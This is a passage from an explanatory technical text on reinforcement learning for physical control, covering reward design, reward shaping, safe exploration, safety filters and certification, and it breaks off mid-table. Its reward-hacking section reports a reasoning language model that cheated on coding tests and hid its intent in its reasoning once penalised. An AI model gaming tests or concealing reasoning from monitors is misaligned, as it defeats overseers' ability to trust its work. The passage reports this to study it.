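| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned policy | Plant: rules | Plant: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
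| Mean runtime of heat-and-power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The simulated comparison covered 90 days but the real one covered only three, and the real tests began with different amounts of stored heat, so the small difference in cost at the plant means little. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss because it was three times as large as with the old controller.

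Some of the problems were already present in simulation. In both settings, the policy kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never used the second heat-and-power unit. This kept the network stable but didn't take advantage of price differences between hours. Lademann and colleagues mainly blame the missing forecasts, the reward weights and a discount factor that gave too little weight to later savings. At three minutes per step, a day has 480 steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a saving one day ahead would keep less than 1 per cent of its weight.

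The trial doesn't show how reinforcement learning compares with the best alternatives. *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* lists further experiments with model predictive control and a market-based controller on the same network.

### When the plant changes

A policy that works well at first may not suit the plant a few years later. Lademann and colleagues point out that boilers and generators gradually lose efficiency, companies add equipment, and electricity tariffs change. Engineers may then have to update the simulator, retrain the policy and search again for suitable training settings.

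Gazi and colleagues observe that deep reinforcement learning has tended to succeed where the environment changes little. The policy that beat champion players of the driving simulator Gran Turismo didn't need updating after training because the game's physics and rules stayed the same. A policy that infers conditions from recent history can handle some changes, such as a worn motor, if its training covered them, but it can't operate a new boiler that wasn't in the simulator and that none of its actions control.

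Lademann and colleagues plan to try offline reinforcement learning, which could use the plant's own operating records and reduce the need for a detailed simulator. They also think the policy could keep learning while it runs the heating network, if it can explore safely and learn from few samples.

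## Does a high reward mean that the task was done as intended?

A high return shows that a policy scored well on the reward its designers chose, which may not match what they wanted. At the ETA Research Factory, Lademann and colleagues partly blamed their reward weights when the heating policy failed to take advantage of changing electricity prices. Better weights can fix some problems of this kind, but not all goals can be expressed as a reward.

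### Which goals can a reward express?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Murphy notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is everything that happens in an episode. They proved that a reward can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

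- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
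- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice, and they guarantee that each whole history can be given a score. The fifth makes it possible to split that score into Markov rewards, each of which depends only on the latest step. The factor is the discount factor, which may vary from step to step.

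Continuity excludes some common views about safety. Suppose that arriving by car is better than staying parked, which is better than crashing. Continuity then requires that there be some probability of a crash at which setting out is exactly as good as staying parked. No reward can therefore express the goal of a designer who insists that no risk of a crash is ever worth taking.

Limits on averages can violate independence. Suppose a plant should produce as much as possible while its average emissions stay at or below 10. Option A gives an output of 6 with emissions of 10, and option B gives an output of 10 with emissions of 12. A is better because B breaks the limit. If the plant instead uses A or B on half of all days, and option C, with an output of 2 and emissions of 4, on the other days, then average output and emissions are 4 and 7 with A, and 6 and 8 with B. Both mixtures are within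 the limit, so B is now better, and no single reward can produce both rankings.

Completeness is also a restriction. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't represent goals that a designer considers impossible to compare.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. If the robot can start in any cell, all four directions have to be equally good in every cell, so a zigzag path earns as much as a straight one. Adding the robot's previous direction to the state solves this, because the reward can then depend on whether the robot has turned.

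In another of their examples, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both earn the same return, so no reward can favour one over the other. Bowling and colleagues don't count a preference between them as a goal, since both policies lead to the same histories. Safety engineers may still care about the difference, because an emergency response has to be right even if no emergency occurs in training.

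Abel and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a small, fully known environment or reports that none exists. In nearly all the settings they tried, some of the randomly chosen tasks had no suitable reward. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This could matter to developers who train one policy on many simulated machines.

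### Paying for progress

Even when a suitable reward exists, it may be too sparse to learn from, so designers often add rewards for progress, a technique called reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles, collecting the reward again on every lap.

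Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher closer to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

We can check the theorem on a simple example with two states, A and B. The agent can move back and forth between them, or leave B for the goal, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. Starting from A, going straight to the goal is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and moving back and forth forever is worth 0.

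If the designer adds 1 for each move from A to B, going straight to the goal is worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, but circling is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or 5.26, so the best policy is to circle. With potential-based shaping and potentials of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for the goal, moving from A to B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, moving back earns −1, and the final move earns 4 − 1 = 3.

| Extra reward | Straight to the goal | Circling forever |
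|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0 |
| +1 for A to B | 4.6 | 5.26 |
| +1 for A to B, −1 for B to A | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Potential-based | 0.9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6 | 0 |

The third row shows that an equal penalty for moving back isn't quite enough. Because the penalty comes one step later, it counts for slightly less, so circling still earns a small net reward.

Potential-based shaping works because it adds each state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, with discounting taken into account. All the potentials cancel except the starting state's, which is the same for every policy. In tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero, because otherwise a crash and a success could receive different bonuses.

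Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the environment's transitions and original rewards, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. Their theorem covers only the best policy, and doesn't guarantee that a given potential will speed up learning or that the original reward was right.

### How many crashes a driving reward tolerates

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars. They judged that 13 used shaping, for example by rewarding cars for overtaking or staying in the middle of the lane. Of the ten publications they studied in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true goal or discussed whether it was safe in Ng's sense.

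The simplest test compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. One gave a point per metre and deducted 0.00002 points for a wrecked car. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway scored 501 after small adjustments for speed and lane position, while staying parked scored 0.

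For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even point that continuity requires. One was for crossing a junction. It gave 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Under their assumptions, a successful crossing scored 0.8, staying parked until time ran out scored −1 and a crash halfway scored −10.1. Driving is as good as staying parked when the car makes about five successful crossings for every crash:

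(5.06 × 0.8 − 10.1) / 6.06 ≈ −1

Each crossing is only about 20 metres long, so under this reward, driving scores higher than staying parked even if the car crashes every 110 metres. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, the same is true of a car that crashes every 1.02 kilometres. That is about 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 crash in the United States, according to a rough estimate by Knox and colleagues.

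The junction reward's crash penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to set a standard of at most one crash per 2,000 kilometres, roughly the rate for drunk teenage drivers. With a penalty that large, an unskilled agent can learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true level as the agent improves.

The calculations assume certain routes and speeds and leave out discounting, which nearly all the publications used in training. These choices could shift the figures considerably, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. One of the seven rewards that favoured crashing was for a racing game. All the rewards came from research projects, mostly in simulators, so the audit doesn't show how commercial self-driving cars behave.

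### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. Knox and colleagues consider the term unfair to the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed reward.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that learned to place itself between a camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. It earned reward without grasping the object because a learned reward model scored the task from the camera image. Language models can also learn to earn reward without doing the task as intended. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model in training had learned to cheat on programming tasks that rewarded it for passing tests. For example, it ended the program with the code that signals success before all the tests had run. When the researchers also penalised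 the model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and often went on cheating.

Skalse and colleagues formally define when a true reward and a proxy, the reward used in training, form a hackable pair. The pair is hackable if one policy has a higher true return than another but a lower proxy return. Training on the proxy could then replace the better policy with the worse one.

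In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, a less valuable choice can't score higher than a more valuable one, as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms.

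If the robot may choose at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has a proxy return and a true return of 0.5, while one that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if all random policies are allowed, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same return. Considering only policies with a nearly optimal proxy return doesn't help.

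The definition is very strict because it counts any wrongly ranked pair of policies, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking, and wrote in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid hacking with some care. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical threshold. It counts reward hacking only if optimising a plausible proxy gives a lower true return than a baseline, such as typical human driving.

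Hacking can also start suddenly. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true and proxy returns rose together at first, but then the true return collapsed while the proxy return kept rising. A policy that behaved well halfway through training may therefore behave badly by the end.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also fail when the reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy learns an unintended goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. When conditions change, it still acts skilfully but pursues the wrong goal.

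In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents with PPO on many different levels, and the only reward was 10 for getting the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, but in the tests the researchers put it in random places that the agent could reach.

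The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, though it could still avoid enemies and obstacles. In training, going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Counting coins alone can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later test in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent could have done better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

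Varied training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Variation helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The agent had learned to find cheese in the top right corner, and it kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area in training.

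In another test, the researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. When they made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

Training rewards can't reveal goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns a different goal from the intended one, if both goals lead to the same reward during training. For example, if a delivery robot's destination is always next to a window in the simulator, the robot may learn to go to the window instead of the destination. Randomising the robot's mass and the floor's friction won't necessarily help, because the destination is still next to the window. The designers have to move the destination away from the window.

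### What the remedies can do

Adding terms to the reward covers more of what the designers want. A driving reward might include progress, collisions, fuel, traffic law and comfort. If it omits comfort, for example, the agent has no incentive to drive comfortably. Each term must also measure its goal well. Knox and colleagues point out that a reward for distance covered gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest, although most passengers would prefer the second.

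The terms also need weights. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the policy behaved well. A reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm and length of training used to tune it. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every term in money, so that designers have to state what a crash costs. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

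Developers can instead learn a reward from demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. This helps when people can recognise good behaviour but can't describe it in a formula. However, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that several different rewards often fit such data equally well, even with unlimited data (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). An agent can also exploit mistakes in a learned reward, as the grasping robot did. Skalse and Howe's team recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment.

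*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes using feedback to correct a faulty reward. It proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy. If the reference is an existing controller, the new policy is guaranteed to do no worse than that controller, but it may still fall well short of what the designers intended.

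A hard constraint, such as a maximum crash rate, lets designers set a limit without deciding how much progress would make up for a crash. Constrained learning, which the next section covers, trains policies under such limits. Designers still have to identify each danger and measure it correctly, so a constraint on crashes would not stop a robot from blocking its own camera.

Tests that don't use the reward can catch mistakes in the reward. Imrie and colleagues recommend assuming that the reward reveals very little about a policy's overall behaviour. They set safety requirements before designing the reward, and have an independent team write the plan for checking those requirements. In their example, a delivery vehicle must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions, and must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A tester can check both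 without knowing how the designers rewarded the vehicle.

Developers should still report the return alongside these results. If a car crashes often, a low return may mean that the learning algorithm failed to find a good policy, while a high return means that the reward is badly specified. Testers also have to change the conditions to detect goal misgeneralisation, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin.

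## Can an agent be kept safe while it learns and acts?

A designer can set a limit on crashes, but an agent that learns only by trial and error has to crash to find out which actions cause crashes. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of test tasks for this problem, illustrates the goal with a self-driving car that learns to avoid crashes without ever having one. Trial and error alone can't achieve this, so every method brings in knowledge from outside the agent's own experience.

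### What somebody has to know beforehand

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that the difficulty arises for any agent that is certain to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never stop trying things, because an action that has always had one result may have a better one next time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that it even has to explore every trap, since traps "might contain hidden treasure".

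The theorem covers environments where no course of action earns almost the maximum reward forever. In these environments, with probability 1, every possible event either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

Avoiding this result requires either ruling out some environments in advance, as control engineers usually can, or giving the agent a guide. The paper takes the second approach, using a mentor who explores in the agent's place. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to defer to them.

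Other methods rely on other kinds of knowledge:

| Method | What somebody has to know beforehand | What the method offers |
|---|---|---|
| Training in a simulator | How the machine and its surroundings behave, including the dangers | No real harm during training |
| Mentor | How to act safely in the task | Performance at least as good as the mentor's in the long run |
| Limit on average cost | Which events are unsafe, so that a program can count them | Few violations on average, usually only after training |
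| Growing a safe region | A safe place to start, and how quickly conditions can change beyond it | Safety while learning, often with high probability |
| Shield | Every state and move that matters for safety | No violations, if the model is right |
| Barrier function | The equations of motion, the strength of the brakes or motors, and a formula for the safe states | No violations, if the model is right |

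Training in a simulator prepares a policy only for the dangers that the simulator's builders included.

### Limiting the average cost

The most common approach is to count unsafe events separately from the reward. A constrained Markov decision process gives each step a cost, such as 1 for touching an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and sets a limit d on the expected total cost C(π) of a policy π. The agent has to find the policy with the highest expected return R(π) among those that stay within the limit.

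Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that setting a constraint is better than subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. A designer who wants at most one collision in a hundred trips can't work out in advance which penalty will produce that rate. With a constraint, the designer sets the limit and the algorithm searches for a penalty that meets it.

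It usually does this with the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The policy changes to increase L, while the multiplier λ changes to reduce it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation". After each batch of episodes, the program updates it by

λ ← max(0, λ + η[C − d])

where C is the average cost in the batch and η is a step size.

Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.02 and λ is 0.4. A fast policy has a return of 30 and a cost of 40, and a careful one has a return of 20 and a cost of 20. Leaving out the constant λd, the fast policy scores 30 − 0.4 × 40 = 14 and the careful one scores 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 12, so the agent chooses the fast policy. Its cost exceeds the limit by 15, so λ rises to 0.4 + 0.02 × 15 = 0.7. The fast policy now scores 2 and the careful one scores 6, so the agent switches to the careful policy.

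The careful policy is below the limit, so each further update lowers λ by 0.1. After three updates, λ is back at 0.4 and the fast policy scores higher again. Real policies change more gradually, but such oscillation is a well-known problem. The plain update adds up past errors, as the integral term of a PID controller does. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel reduced the oscillation by adding the proportional and derivative terms.

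The average cost over those four rounds is exactly 25, although one round was well over the limit. The constraint allows this because it applies only to the average. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, an agent may spend one step in 40 in a danger zone, or one whole episode in 40 there and no time there in the others. If a fatal crash has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.01 allows an average of one fatal crash per 100 trips.

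Designers can set stricter constraints by limiting the probability that an episode's cost passes some threshold, limiting the average cost over only the worst episodes, or setting a separate limit for every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to give each state its own multiplier. According to the paper, such a network makes the oscillation worse and can wrongly penalise safe places close to a hazard.

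### How many violations remain

Ray and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box past obstacles. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Averaged over 18 tasks, PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier had about a quarter as many unsafe steps during training as ordinary PPO, but its return was about a quarter as high. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep every update within the limit, cut unsafe steps by about a third but still exceeded the limit on nearly all the tasks.

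The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so even an agent that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues explain that standard methods without a replay buffer "must continually experience unsafe events" to learn about them. Once such an agent behaves safely, its new data contain no accidents, so nothing corrects a drift back towards danger until accidents happen again.

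In the *CRAX* benchmark (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), PPO with a multiplier finished within the same limit of 25 in 23 of 24 tests, compared with 3 for ordinary PPO. The version with the multiplier again earned low rewards. Two other methods, P3O and FOCOPS, more often earned the highest reward among the safe policies, but they also exceeded the limit more often.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to any limit above zero, arguing that no number of violations is acceptable if any one of them could be a catastrophe. They set the limit to zero for ten existing methods and compared these with their own method on the newer Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The table shows some results for a wheel-less robot that has to reach goals in a crowded arena, after 20 million steps of training.

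| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average cost per episode | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 110 | 7.2 |
| PPO with multiplier | 47% | 42 | 2.8 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 18 | 2.4 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 79% | 17 | 0.1 |
| CPO | 86% | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | 8.7 | −2.5 |

C-TRPO was the safest of the eleven methods on this task, but it still had a violation in about one in eight episodes. Its return was also negative, so it was not useful. Several methods did much better on easier tasks, such as keeping a hopping robot below a speed limit, where CPO had no violations.

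When the cost limit is zero, the multiplier λ can only rise, because the average cost can never be below zero. If λ starts low, the agent behaves dangerously for a long time, and if it rises too high, the agent may stay too cautious to do the task. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding a safeguard when their policies go into use. They tested only finished policies and assume that training happens where violations do no harm.

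Some proofs cover the learning period. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm whose total violation stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. However, the algorithm first estimates what is safe, and any policy it runs during this phase may be unsafe.

### Growing a region known to be safe

An agent can avoid that first phase if engineers give it a safe starting point and a rule for judging what lies just beyond that point. The simplest rule is a limit on how quickly conditions can change.

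Suppose a program is searching for the fastest safe setting of a pump. Vibration must not exceed 10 units, and the engineers know that it changes by at most 2 units per mark on the speed dial. At mark 5 the program measures a vibration of 4. Vibration can't pass 10 within (10 − 4)/2 = 3 marks, so every setting from 2 to 8 is safe. The program tries 8 and measures 7, which shows that settings up to 9.5 are safe. At 9.5 it measures 9, which extends the safe region to mark 10, and vibration has stayed below the limit at every setting tried.

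The guarantee holds only if vibration changes no faster than the assumed bound. If it could change by 4 units per mark, the first jump, to mark 8, might have produced a vibration of 16. An overcautious bound of 6 would have allowed a first move of only one mark. The program also can't cross a range of unsafe settings. If the pump shakes badly between marks 11 and 13, the program will never try mark 15, even if the pump runs smoothly there. With noisy measurements, methods of this kind usually fit a statistical model and call a setting safe when the model's upper estimate stays within the limit, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

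For a moving machine, the agent also has to know that it can get back. This is where a Lyapunov function helps, the measure of distance from the target that falls as the machine settles. Take the one-variable machine whose best policy shrinks a deviation s to 0.4s at each step. Suppose the real machine differs from the model by an unknown error. Tests show that the error is at most 0.2 for deviations up to 1, and engineers know that it grows by at most 1 for each further unit of deviation. From a deviation of s greater than 1, the next deviation is then at most

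0.4s + 0.2 + (s − 1)

This is smaller than s as long as s is below 2. The agent can therefore experiment at deviations up to 2, although it has tested only up to 1. It may try a new action if the next state is certain to lie inside this region, because the old policy will bring it back from there. If the new data show smaller errors, the region grows.

In 2017 Felix Berkenkamp, Matteo Turchetta, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause used a Lyapunov function and a statistical model in this way on a simulated pendulum. Their program began with a policy that worked only near the upright position, then improved it and enlarged the safe region without letting the pendulum fall.

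### Shields

The policy proposes actions to maximize reward, and a separate safety filter checks whether each one is safe. The filter can be used both during and after training, whether the actions come from a neural network, a partly trained agent or a person.

Schoellig and colleagues explain that safety requires a set of states from which the machine can stay within its limits for all future time. Checking only that the next state is within the limits isn't enough. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres a second hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The methods differ mainly in how they find the set of safe states.

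A shield finds it by working through a formal model, often a list of states and possible moves. For example, suppose a tank overflows above 10 litres. At each step its level rises by 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 1 or 2 if it is closed. The valve obeys each order one step late. A program computes the shield as follows:

1. It marks every state in which the tank has overflowed.
2. It marks every state from which an overflow may follow whatever the agent orders. These are 9 and 10 litres with the valve about to open, because the level could rise by 2 and the new order comes too late.
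3. It repeats step 2 with the newly marked states until it finds no more. In this example it finds none, because at 8 litres an order to close still works in time.
4. For each unmarked state, it lists the orders that can't lead to a marked one.

When the valve is open, the agent may order it to stay open if the tank holds up to 6 litres. At 7 litres the shield blocks that order, because the tank might reach 9 litres with the valve still open. The shield can either remove forbidden orders before the agent chooses or replace a bad choice afterwards. The model covers only levels and valve positions, so the agent is free to learn anything else, such as when water is cheapest.

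The list becomes very long for a machine with continuous states. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does a similar backward calculation on a grid and finds almost the largest possible safe set. But for an aircraft with eight state variables, a grid with 50 points per variable would have about 3.9 × 10¹³ points.

A program can also learn which actions to forbid, but it can't reliably block unsafe actions until it has learned which ones they are. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned mask made more mistakes early in training but lowered violations almost to zero by the end.

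### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the list of states with a formula. The designer looks for a function b(s) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. In its simplest form, the condition on each action is

b(s′) − b(s) ≥ −κb(s)

where s′ is the next state that the model predicts and κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, b may lose at most a tenth of its value in one step. A positive b can therefore shrink towards zero but never pass it. Among the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy asked for.

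Consider a car driving straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is p metres, its speed is v metres a second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second. Distance alone would be a bad choice for b, because the filter would start braking too late. A better choice subtracts the distance the car needs to stop:

b = p − v²/(2 × 5)

At 20 metres a second the stopping distance is 40 metres, so b is 20 when the wall is 60 metres away. The filter checks the car ten times a second. If the acceleration is a, the model predicts that b will be 18 − 0.405a − 0.001a² at the next check. The condition requires b to be at least 0.9 × 20 = 18, so a can't be positive. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter changes it to 0, and the car holds its speed.

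| Distance at 20 m/s | b | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Policy asks for | Car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 9.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 45 m | 5 | −3.7 | 2 | −3.7 |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 | 2 | −5 |

The filter does not intervene when the wall is far away, and it takes over gradually as the car gets closer. Full braking always keeps b constant, so if b starts at zero or above, at least one action meets the condition.

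Such a formula is easy to find for a car on a straight road but difficult to find for most nonlinear machines. A predictive safety filter does not need one. At every step, it looks for a plan that starts with the proposed action, stays within the limits and ends in a small region where a known controller can hold the machine. If it finds one, it allows the action. Like model predictive control, this takes more computing at each step.

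### Flight tests on a modified F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of control barrier functions on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft. The aircraft was the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter that Lockheed Martin modified for testing autonomy software. The flights took place with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024.

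A human pilot was flying, not a learned policy. The researchers asked the pilot to try to break the limits. Their filter, called Guardrails, worked like this:

1. It simulated a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.
2. It found the smallest safety margin, h, along that manoeuvre.
3. It calculated λ = e^(−βh), where β sets how sharply the filter steps in. (This λ has nothing to do with the Lagrangian multiplier.) A large margin gives a λ near 0, and no margin gives 1.
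4. It sent the aircraft a blend of (1 − λ) times the pilot's command and λ times the backup command.

If the pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees a second, the backup manoeuvre rolls away at 20, and λ is 0.75, the aircraft rolls away at 5 degrees a second.

The team completed all 14 planned tests in five flights.

| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
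| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then dive through the floor | Stayed within the limits |
| Geofence (the edge of a forbidden area) | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll into it | Stayed outside |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load together | Attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | Kept to the fence and floor, with small excesses in load |

Guardrails limited the load simply by capping what the pilot could command, so this wasn't really a test of barrier functions. The cap was set on the assumption that the aircraft would follow the command without overshooting, but the real aircraft overshot. Guardrails also protected only against the dangers on its list. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the researchers suggest adding limits on its pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

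The results are good evidence that a filter of this kind can run on a fast aircraft and enforce its limits against a determined pilot, but weaker evidence that it can do so against a learned policy. A pilot tests a limit a few times, while a policy that trains behind a filter can try millions of variations and may find a gap. Learned policies have flown the same aircraft, including in mock dogfights in 2023 with safety pilots on board, but these tests didn't put one behind Guardrails. Singletary also runs 3Laws, which develops such safety systems, so independent tests would be valuable.

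### Objections to filters

A filter's guarantee applies to its model, which may be wrong. If the car's brakes can slow it by only 4 metres a second every second, it hits the wall at about 9 metres a second even with full braking from 40 metres away. Engineers can design for the weakest brakes they expect, and Schoellig and colleagues describe versions of all these filters that allow for the largest possible model error. Singletary and colleagues say that a margin on the commanded load, or a better model of how the aircraft responds, could have removed their overshoots. They also cite theory showing that a filter based on a simplified model can still protect the full machine. None of these measures helps if the real error is larger than expected.

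The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the machine's position. A distance sensor that reads 3 metres too long would make the car brake 3 metres too late. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from every reading, but this doesn't help when a camera system fails to detect the obstacle. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, points out that learned vision systems are hard to verify and that a monitor has no correct answer to compare their output with while the machine is running. One option is to give the filter its own simpler sensors, though this works better for enforcing an altitude limit than for driving on a crowded street.

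Every margin makes the filter more cautious. With κ = 0.1, the filter holds back the accelerating car at 68 metres, although the car could stop in 40. Raising κ to 0.5 delays this to about 46 metres but makes the braking more abrupt. Guardrails intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it. A sharper response could reduce the bobbing but would give the pilot less control, which the researchers didn't want. More data can ease the trade-off, because a more accurate model needs smaller margins.

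Sometimes no action is safe. If a pedestrian appears 30 metres ahead of the car at 20 metres a second, b is −10 and even full braking ends in a collision at 10 metres a second. Filters can allow for this with soft constraints, which permit a violation but penalise its size, so the filter still brakes as hard as it can. Designers can also prevent some such cases by treating the edge of the sensors' view as a wall. If the car can see only 30 metres, the filter keeps it below about 17 metres a second, slow enough to stop for anything stationary that comes into view, though at that speed it would still hit a person who steps out from behind a van ten metres ahead.

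## Why is a learned policy hard to certify?

A safety filter can keep a learned policy away from the dangers in the filter's model, but no airline may fly with either until an aviation authority certifies them, which means accepting the evidence that they are safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft systems in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Both agencies developed their software rules for programs that people write line by line. A trained policy fits those rules badly, partly because it is usually a neural network and partly because it learned by trial and error.

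### What certification requires of ordinary software

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) outlines the usual approach for aircraft, which rests on three industry standards. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and how serious the results would be, following ARP4761.
2. They turn these hazards into safety requirements and give each component an assurance level according to severity, following ARP4754.
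3. Programmers break the requirements down until they are detailed enough to code, following DO-178C. They record which requirement each piece of code serves.
4. Testers derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. If some code never runs or serves no requirement, somebody has to explain why it is there.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
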